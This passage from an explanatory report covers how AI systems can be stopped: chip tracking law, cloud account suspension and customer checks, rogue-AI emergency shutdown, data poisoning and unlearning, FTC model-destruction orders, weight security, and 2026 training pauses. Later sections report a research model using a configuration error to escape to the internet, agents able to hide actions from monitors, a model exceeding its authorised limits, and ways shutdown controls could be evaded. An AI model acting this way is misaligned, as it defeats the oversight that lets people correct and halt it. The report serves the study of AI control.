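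The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. Location checks would qualify, and so would periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who expects an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. A signal-delay check is harder to prepare for because a server can run it at any moment.

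Nvidia was building a form of chip tracking even though an industry group that included it had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, it announced that the service would be mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

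Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. According to TecnoAndroid, the company also gave no timetable and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during government audits.

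The new rule does not give Nvidia a kill switch, because the software can report a chip's location but cannot disable the chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). Customers install and manage the software themselves, so a smuggler could leave it off. If a chip stopped reporting, Nvidia would have a reason to investigate and perhaps to refuse further sales to that customer, but the chip would keep running.

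In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but that the White House had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

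Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations. It would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law around the turn of the year, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. An off-switch could still return later, because the committee's version also requires the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

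## Data centres and cloud accounts

A company that rents out chips in its own data centre can cut off a customer today, whereas nobody can yet switch off a smuggled chip remotely. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, gave this as a reason to control rented computing power as well as chip sales.

### From one job to a whole site

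At the narrowest, a compute provider can stop one job, such as a training run or a copy of a model that answers requests. It can also suspend the customer's account, disconnect the customer's machines from the network, shut down a cluster (a group of linked machines that work together), or cut the power to a whole site. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| What the provider stops | Likely speed | Who else is affected | What can restart |
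|---|---|---|---|
| One job | Seconds to minutes | Users of that job | The same job, if the customer's software restarts failed work |
| One customer account | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs there, such as its website or payroll | The service, under another account or at another cloud company, from a backup |
| Network access | Seconds to minutes | Users of the disconnected machines; other customers if they share the connection | Copies elsewhere; the disconnected machines never stop computing |
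| A cluster | Minutes, or longer if the operator saves work first | Every customer sharing the cluster | A training run, from its last saved state, on another cluster |
| A site's power | Seconds, once every supply is off | Every customer at the site | Copies at other sites; the site itself when power returns |

Cloud providers routinely suspend accounts, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) rate this as highly feasible in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Blocking a customer's passwords and keys prevents the customer from starting new machines, but machines already running may continue until the provider shuts them down too.

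Disconnecting machines from the network leaves their memory and logs intact for investigators. An agent on those machines can no longer reach outside tools or receive instructions. A training run may continue, since it needs little contact with the outside world.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down, because data centres have batteries and generators for power outages. To stop it, the electricity utility would have to cut the grid supply and someone at the site would have to turn off the backup power.

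### A service that moves by itself

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples now runs an open-weight model for its claims assistant, so no developer can withdraw it. It rents servers in Virginia and Dublin from an American cloud company, and in Paris from a French one. Each region normally answers 300 requests a minute and has enough machines for 450. A program on the insurer's premises, called a load balancer, divides the requests among the regions and checks every ten seconds that each is responding.

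The American company then shuts down its Dublin site. After three failed checks, or about thirty seconds, the load balancer sends Dublin's requests to Virginia and Paris. Each site now handles 450 requests a minute, so the service still handles all 900. The insurer bought the load balancer because it handles a deliberate shutdown like any other fault.

If the American company suspends the insurer's whole account, Virginia and Dublin both go. Paris can answer only half the requests until the insurer's software rents more machines there, perhaps within minutes. To be sure of a complete stop, an authority would need four orders:

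1. The American company must suspend the account in every region and shut down the machines already running.
2. The French company must do the same at the same moment, because a delay would leave time to copy the model to a third company.
3. Both companies must refuse to open new accounts for the insurer.
4. The insurer must turn off the automatic failover and must not restart the assistant from its backups or on its own machines.

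Ordering the insurer to shut down its assistant is enough if the insurer obeys. Orders to the cloud companies are needed only if the insurer refuses or has lost control of the program. Those orders may have to come from different governments. An American agency cannot simply command a French company, and its order about the Dublin site could conflict with Irish or EU law. Heim and colleagues describe a similar conflict over data that American cloud companies stored abroad. Congress responded with the CLOUD Act of 2018, but that law covers access to data, not shutdowns.

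### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can more easily carry out an order that names a customer than one that names a model. It knows who pays, which machines the customer has rented and for how long. To maintain its equipment, it also records power use and traffic between machines, and some providers record how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore conclude that a provider cannot currently cut off one particular model on rented servers. It would have to ask the customer where the model is running, or suspend the whole account. A cloud company that offers the model as its own service does not have this problem, because it loaded the model itself.

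The records do show what kind of work a customer is running. By the same paper's estimate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, and very few customers rent that many. Software can also classify jobs by their technical traces. In research on more than 3,000 jobs, it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly run such test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting customers to a regulator. The same rate would be worse for automatic shutdowns. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 10,000 harmless jobs, the provider would stop 500 of them.

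A customer can disguise a job from the cloud provider by changing its pattern of computation, though this would probably slow the job down. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to hide code and data from the provider, might eventually let customers prove selected facts about a job without revealing the rest. The provider can still turn off a machine that uses it.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

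Heim and colleagues want compute providers to help AI regulators, much as governments already require airlines to check passengers and banks to look out for money laundering. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect model weights and equipment from attackers. As record-keepers, they would keep data on how much computing power each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their use matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or refuse service, for example until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. Regulators would have fewer firms to deal with, because one provider serves many AI companies.

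Enforcement depends heavily on verifying identity, because suspending a customer has little effect if they can return under another name. Egan and Heim propose applying banks' "know your customer" checks to anyone who wants to rent very large amounts of computing power. A provider would collect the company's registration details, directors, owners and stated purpose, compare the names with sanctions lists, and watch for changes in use. The provider would also have to confirm that the customer was a legitimate legal entity, which could stop an AI agent from renting machines for copies of itself unless it had a stolen account or a human accomplice.

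US bank reporting rules have had mixed results. Regulators did not enforce them between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud companies. The companies could detect this by comparing records, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

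Egan and Heim designed their scheme for model training. A finished model receives a stream of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and Ansari finds that nobody has worked out how to check the identities behind them. For a system already in use, the scheme would help mainly when the operator itself rents a great deal of computing power.

### Customer identification in US law

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) published a proposed rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalised the rule. If a provider could not verify a customer, it would have had to take a step such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Commerce could also have required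 a provider to restrict an account, or a whole country's access, but only over foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have let Commerce act against an American developer with a dangerous model.

ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the rule would be ineffective, endanger customers' privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. These objections are weaker against Egan and Heim's version, which would check only the largest users.

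The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version seems to have followed. It rested on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, and Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, lists on its website.

The US government has since concentrated on Chinese customers. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. Operators may also need a licence before they start using chips already on site for such a company. The rule gives foreign operators a strong reason to find out who their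 customers are, even without a general duty to do so.

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce license the remote use of controlled chips directly. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but it had gone no further by late November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow. In early December, Eastland reported, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the defence package, but this Act was not among them.

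### Providers with a stake in the customer

The case for intermediaries is weaker when the provider and the developer are not independent. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so no outside compute provider can refuse to run them there. Other developers rent from their investors. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, which the US Federal Trade Commission had begun to examine that January. An investor that suspends such a customer loses rental income and may reduce the value of its own stake. Heim and colleagues fear that the provider and the developer would collude on false reports to the regulator. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, licences for compute providers and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves.

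A provider whose own models compete with a customer's might suspend that customer on weak evidence, or be slow to restore service after a justified suspension. An appeals process would help the customer, but it would not catch a provider that failed to suspend a company it had invested in, because there would be no suspension to appeal. An outside reviewer would therefore need to see the warnings a provider received as well as the accounts it closed.

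### Emergency shutdown

A compute provider can act only if somebody knows where the system is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider emergencies in which its location may be unknown, such as when a "rogue" AI system has escaped its operator's control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

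Investigators first have to find the hardware. They might trace a system's internet address to a data centre, or use watermarks and text detectors to recognise its output. The paper concedes that the search could be effectively impossible. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not identify its attacker. A victim in that position can protect its own servers but cannot tell a compute provider which account to suspend.

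Authorities would also have to limit the system's spread. The paper suggests identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance-work sites, which a rogue system might use to obtain machines, money or human help. It also proposes finding and fixing security weaknesses in advance, and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with such a system. Most of these measures have to be in place before the emergency. The paper also recommends fail-safes for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where an AI failure could set off other failures.

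Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down the system is technically relatively simple if it remains in data centres. The operators know where their machines are and control their power and network connections. But someone may still have to coordinate several companies and governments, as the insurer's failover shows.

Personal computers have millions of owners and no common operator. If an AI system has spread across them, a single surviving copy could be enough to start it spreading again. In response, the paper lists shutting down parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyberweapons. It presents these as subjects for research, without claiming they would work. Shutting down the grid looks like an especially poor option, because laptops have batteries and copies stored on disk survive a blackout, while hospitals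 and water supplies would suffer immediately. The paper's measures for preventing spread are much more useful.

Barnett and colleagues' readiness ratings show the same divide. The researchers see no technological obstacle to restricting AI at the data-centre level, but say that no working prototypes exist for controls on consumer computers. The data-centre rating is fair for an operator that turns off its own machines, but too generous for chip kill switches, which the paper includes in the same category although they exist only as designs.

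Running the most capable models at scale still requires a data centre. However, Ansari notes that developers can increasingly compress abilities that once needed cloud computing into models small enough to run on consumer hardware, where a compute provider cannot stop them by suspending an account.

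## Training data and live data connections

A compute provider cannot stop a model running on somebody's laptop, but the model may still depend on data that other people hold. Their power to stop the model depends on when it uses the data. A model needs its training data only during training and runs without it afterwards. An assistant retrieves live data while it is answering, from a source such as a mailbox, a database or a web page.

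Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples has fine-tuned its claims assistant on old letters to customers and connected it to the current claims database. A former customer asks the insurer to erase her records. Once the insurer deletes her database entry, the assistant's next search finds nothing. Deleting her letters from the training files doesn't change the trained model, which may still be able to repeat parts of them.

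During training, a program shows the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this a huge number of times, each time starting from the weights left by the previous adjustment. No separate group of weights holds the customer's letters, and nobody can simply subtract their effect, because every later adjustment would have been slightly different without them.

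### Cutting a live connection

A connector is software that lets an assistant reach an outside data source. When an administrator approves one, the source typically issues a token, a credential that specifies what the assistant may read or change. The assistant's program sends the token with each request. If the administrator or the company that hosts the data revokes the token, the source rejects further requests.

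Cutting a live data connection usually stops access immediately, but some sources accept a token until it expires, often after about an hour, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Many assistants also search an index, a processed copy of the documents that makes retrieval faster. The index remains after the connection ends, so the administrator has to delete it as well. Text that the assistant has already read may remain in saved conversations.

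Permissions on the document store allow a narrower stop. If the assistant uses the permissions of the employee who is asking, removing that employee's access to a folder also removes the assistant's access when it works for them. Some companies give the assistant a single account that can read everything and rely on the assistant's program to hide what each employee should not see. This is easier to set up, but a mistake in the program, or a poisoned document like the repair estimate described earlier, can expose the whole store.

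An insurer's assistant that loses its connection to a database may keep answering from what the model learned in training. It might describe a claims procedure that the insurer abandoned years ago, and an employee would have no reason to doubt it. The assistant should therefore report that the database is unavailable and decline questions that depend on it.

### Keeping data out of training

Website owners can try to keep their material away from crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they don't want. Some AI companies run separate crawlers for training and for live search, so a newspaper can refuse the training crawler and still appear in an assistant's search results. Obeying the file is voluntary. Rejecting a crawler's requests at the server or putting pages behind a login works better, although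 a crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary visitor. None of these measures recovers pages already copied.

People whose personal data appears on other people's websites have to rely on the law, including the right to object to the use of their data, which is much easier for developers to honour before training than after it. In November 2026 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported that ten large developers, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised improvements. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the regulator had examined how developers handle the right to object and criticised vague descriptions of what they train on.

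Developers have their own reason to keep some data out, because attackers can manipulate training data to change how the resulting model behaves. This is called data poisoning. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, in which someone alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, in which someone plants material on the open web for developers to collect. For example, an insider who labels images for an abuse detector could mislabel some so that the detector misses certain kinds of abuse. Attackers can also poison the ratings people give a model's answers, if the developer uses those ratings for further training.

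The defences follow the data from its source to the training run:

1. The developer checks where the data came from and whether anyone has tampered with the source.
2. A cryptographic signature, which the supplier computes from the file's contents, no longer matches if anyone changes the file afterwards.
3. Access controls on storage limit who can alter the data, and each training job can reach only the data it needs.
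4. The developer records the origin of each dataset, every change made to it and the models trained on it.

A signature proves only that a file is the one the supplier signed. If the supplier collected a poisoned web page before signing the collection, the signature will still be valid. The developer has to rely on source checks and data inspection to guard against indirect poisoning. The records in the fourth step cannot prevent an attack, but they show which models to withdraw after someone discovers one. A developer with dozens of models and no such records may have to suspect every model.

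### Making a model forget

A developer that finds unlawful or poisoned material in a finished model's training data can retrain the model from scratch without it. This is reliable if the developer can find every copy, but it is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result more cheaply by adjusting the trained model until it loses specific data or knowledge. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text while preserving its performance on everything else.

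Those two aims conflict, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed one consequence in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). After unlearning with methods designed to protect the model's general usefulness, a model retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Quantizing the models to four bits per weight, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, raised that share to 83%.

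The unlearning methods had changed the models' weights only slightly, to avoid damaging other abilities. Quantization, which rounds the weights, wiped out many of those changes without anyone giving the models the data again. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.4. Quantization is routine, so a user could undo the unlearning without meaning to. A developer therefore cannot prove removal by testing only the original, uncompressed model. Other unlearning methods may not fail this way, and the researchers propose making larger changes to selected weights.

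The law may require AI companies to remove personal data from trained models more thoroughly than current techniques allow. On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The case concerned online court records, but Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, reports that the ruling raised the question of whether people could make AI companies erase their data from trained models. Most of the technical and legal experts in the article doubt that this is feasible at present. Several would accept preventing disclosure instead, for instance with filters that block answers containing the person's details. A filter can keep those details from ordinary users of a hosted service, but the information stays in the weights, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model without the filter.

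### Ordering a company to destroy a model

If nobody can reliably remove the data from a model, a regulator can demand the destruction of the whole model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first used it in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms or equations that originated even partly in the data, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

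Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, but outside three US states and the European Union, it was on by default and users could not turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The FTC proposed a settlement in January 2021 and finalized it unchanged that May.

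The Rite Aid case was about how the pharmacy chain used face recognition, which it ran in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers because of them. A federal judge signed the settlement on 23 February 2024.

The Everalbum deadlines below come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, and the Rite Aid deadlines come from its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

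| Company | What the order required | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Delete photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum | Delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not consented to them | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum | Delete all models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with biometric information from Ever's users | 90 days | Sworn statement |
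| Rite Aid | Delete customers' photos and videos connected with the face-recognition system, and all data, models and algorithms derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Identify outside recipients of this material, except government bodies, and instruct them to delete it | 60 days | Copies of the instructions and of any replies |

Everalbum could keep material another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. The order did not ban the company from face recognition, so it could train a replacement on the photos of users who gave express consent. Rite Aid could not rebuild its system so soon, because its order also banned face recognition in its stores and online shops for five years.

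Neither deletion clause requires an independent expert to search the company's computers. A full search would be hard because a copied model may sit in a backup, on a portable drive or with a contractor, and the company knows best where to look. The FTC therefore makes the company swear, under penalty of perjury, that the material is gone. The FTC has some ways to check this. Everalbum had to hand over records within ten days of a request and allow interviews with willing staff, and FTC investigators could pose as customers. Breaching the final order could also bring civil penalties, which the FTC could not impose for the original offence. These powers help mainly when there is already reason for suspicion, such as a tip from a former employee. A company may also honestly swear that the material is gone when it has forgotten a copy.

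The FTC (2021) promised the World Privacy Forum in a letter that it would publish Everalbum's compliance report after removing confidential material. Publication lets outsiders compare the report with what they know, but it is still Everalbum's own account.

The proof is even weaker for Rite Aid's outside recipients. The company had to demand written confirmation from them and forward whatever it received, but the order could not guarantee that they would reply. Rite Aid did not have to ask police forces that had received images.

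### How far the remedy reaches

Both companies agreed to their orders and gave up the right to challenge them in court. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get settlement terms that a judge might not grant. A large developer with a valuable model would have much more reason to fight than a photo app company or a bankrupt pharmacy chain, and these two settlements do not establish that the FTC would win that fight.

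Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy is often inappropriate, partly because regulators have extended it from models built on unlawfully collected data to models whose use causes harm. Her objection has some force in the Rite Aid case, where the ban protected shoppers from further false accusations, while deleting the old models mainly ensured that nobody else would use them. The Everalbum order is easier to justify, because a company that could keep the model would keep most of what it had gained from the photos. But the order's words "in whole or in part" would be severe if a regulator applied them to a general-purpose model, because a small amount of unlawful data could force a company to delete a system that millions of people use for unrelated work.

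The FTC has become more reluctant to order data deletion. Deletion was a common term in its privacy settlements under former chair Lina Khan, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said such orders are seen as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the government had already told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

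On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. In 2014 OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that no outsider knows whether other companies hold models derived from the photos.

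### Who holds the control

Whoever holds data has the most control before training, and loses nearly all of that control when a developer obtains a copy. OkCupid could have kept its users' photos out of Clarifai's training data by refusing to send them in 2014. The users had the strongest reason to refuse, but nobody asked them. Once Clarifai had trained its models, neither OkCupid nor its users could switch them off, and Clarifai reported deleting them only about twelve years later.

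The deployer has the quickest control over live data connections, because it chooses which sources its assistant may consult and can remove one without asking the model's developer. The data's host can also cut the connection. Either can act on a suspicion and restore access the next day if the suspicion proves unfounded, whereas a developer that destroys a model by mistake may have to pay to train it again.

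Regulators and courts can order a finished model destroyed, but they depend on whoever has the weights to carry out the order. That is manageable when one company holds every copy, but not when the developer has published the weights.

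## Model weights and the developer's own power to stop

A developer that holds the only copies of a model's weights can stop all use of the model without anyone else's help. It sets its servers to refuse new requests and clears the weights from their memory. It can keep the file in storage to restore the service later. These steps don't affect copies that somebody else holds, because the weights can run without any connection to the developer.

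A developer that has published its weights can delete the file from its website and ask other sites to do the same, which prevents some new downloads. It may also be able to end the licence under which people use the model. That would give it the authority to stop them but not the ability, and it would not know who most of them were.

A stolen copy is equally out of reach, and the developer may not know that it exists. The thief also escapes the developer's classifiers, which run as separate programs. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Theft tends to produce fewer copies than publication, because a thief who wants an advantage over others has a reason to keep the weights private. The police might therefore still shut down every copy if they found the thief in time.

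### Protecting the only copies

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. They also defined five security levels (SL), according to the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1 keeps out amateurs.
- SL2 keeps out professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with limited effort.
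- SL3 keeps out cybercrime groups and dishonest employees.
- SL4 keeps out the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 keeps out the same agencies when the theft is one of their top priorities.

The report recommends storing weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to them, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use the model. According to the report, developers are unlikely to reach SL5 quickly or without help from governments.

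A large weights file takes longer to steal, which gives the developer's security team more time to notice. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to 100 megabits a second, copying the file takes about 22 hours. At one megabit a second, it takes about three months. A thief could halve either time by first quantizing the weights to four bits.

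Developers now also have to consider their own models as possible attackers, because a model in training runs on the machines that hold its weights. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was tightening access to model weights. It also expected open models to be comparably capable soon. If that happens, even perfect security would only delay the spread of these abilities.

### How much time secrecy buys

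In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. With that lag, if a developer withdrew the most capable closed model in June, anyone could download a model about as capable by September. The estimate is more than a year old, and it measures general capability. The lag in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter.

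People with older weights can partly close the gap by using more computing power on each answer, for example by having the model make many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. The user has to supply the computing power for the extra attempts, so this method is less useful to somebody with a laptop than to somebody with a data centre.

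Researchers disagree about what can still be controlled once capable weights are public. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models make controls on computing power partly obsolete, and Gomes, who argues that restricting such models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. Alexander's argument fits a single user who runs a model on one machine. An operation that runs thousands of copies fits Gomes's argument better, because it still needs rented servers, which a compute provider can shut down.

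### When developers stopped their own work

A developer normally holds every copy of a model it is still training, so it can stop training without anyone else's consent. OpenAI did this several times in 2026, and Anthropic also paused some of its training. Most of these stops affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour attempts that score well.

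| Company | Made public | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly; others were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given |
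| Anthropic | 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI was still citing it as a held-back model on 18 November |

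OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer stops to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the stops. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" about raising safety standards and preparing for similar advances elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

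OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The company had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its last statement would have believed training was still paused.

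OpenAI presented the August pause as a company decision and did not name the person or committee that ordered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The same post confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a model before release is much easier than withdrawing one afterwards, because no customer depends on it yet.

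Pausing and the safeguards that follow are expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Since October it has trained frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit justified this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoids part of the burden by using stored web pages, but a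 competitor that keeps its models online still avoids the expense of training offline.

### Halting a model that is already running

Cancelling next week's training run is easier than stopping a model in the middle of a task. OpenAI's kill switch failed during the incident on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 9 November the company introduced a central stop system for its research, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

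1. A researcher's program registers a job with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
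4. If a monitoring system detects a problem and decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses all its later requests.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds, because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, the engine rejects every request. Like Petrie's chip licences, the system stops work by withholding permission, so an agent cannot keep a job running by blocking an "off" signal. But a breakdown also halts all the research that depends on a model's output.

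Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than 35 seconds. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that nothing is wrong, and OpenAI expects them to pause the job if they can't. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour before anyone used the switch, unless the monitoring system sent the termination request itself.

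The monitoring may also miss some of what agents do. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

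Control Room stops the model's output, but not necessarily the research program that requested it. A script that an agent has already launched could therefore keep deleting files or sending requests until someone stopped it separately. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

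Perez claims that no developer's safety framework provides for halting a running model. A safety framework sets out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did cover this. If Anthropic could not adequately safeguard a model above a certain level of capability, the policy called for withdrawing it and substituting a weaker one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

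OpenAI's 30-minute rule also predates Perez's article of 4 October, and it gives named teams a trigger and a deadline for stopping a running job. But OpenAI published the rule in a blog post and said it would revise its framework later to bring these safeguards together. Perez's claim may therefore be right about the text of the framework at the time, but it already described the company's practice poorly, and Control Room has since made it less accurate. The claim is harder to dismiss for models that the public uses. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking those models down, but having these systems does not determine when the company must use them.

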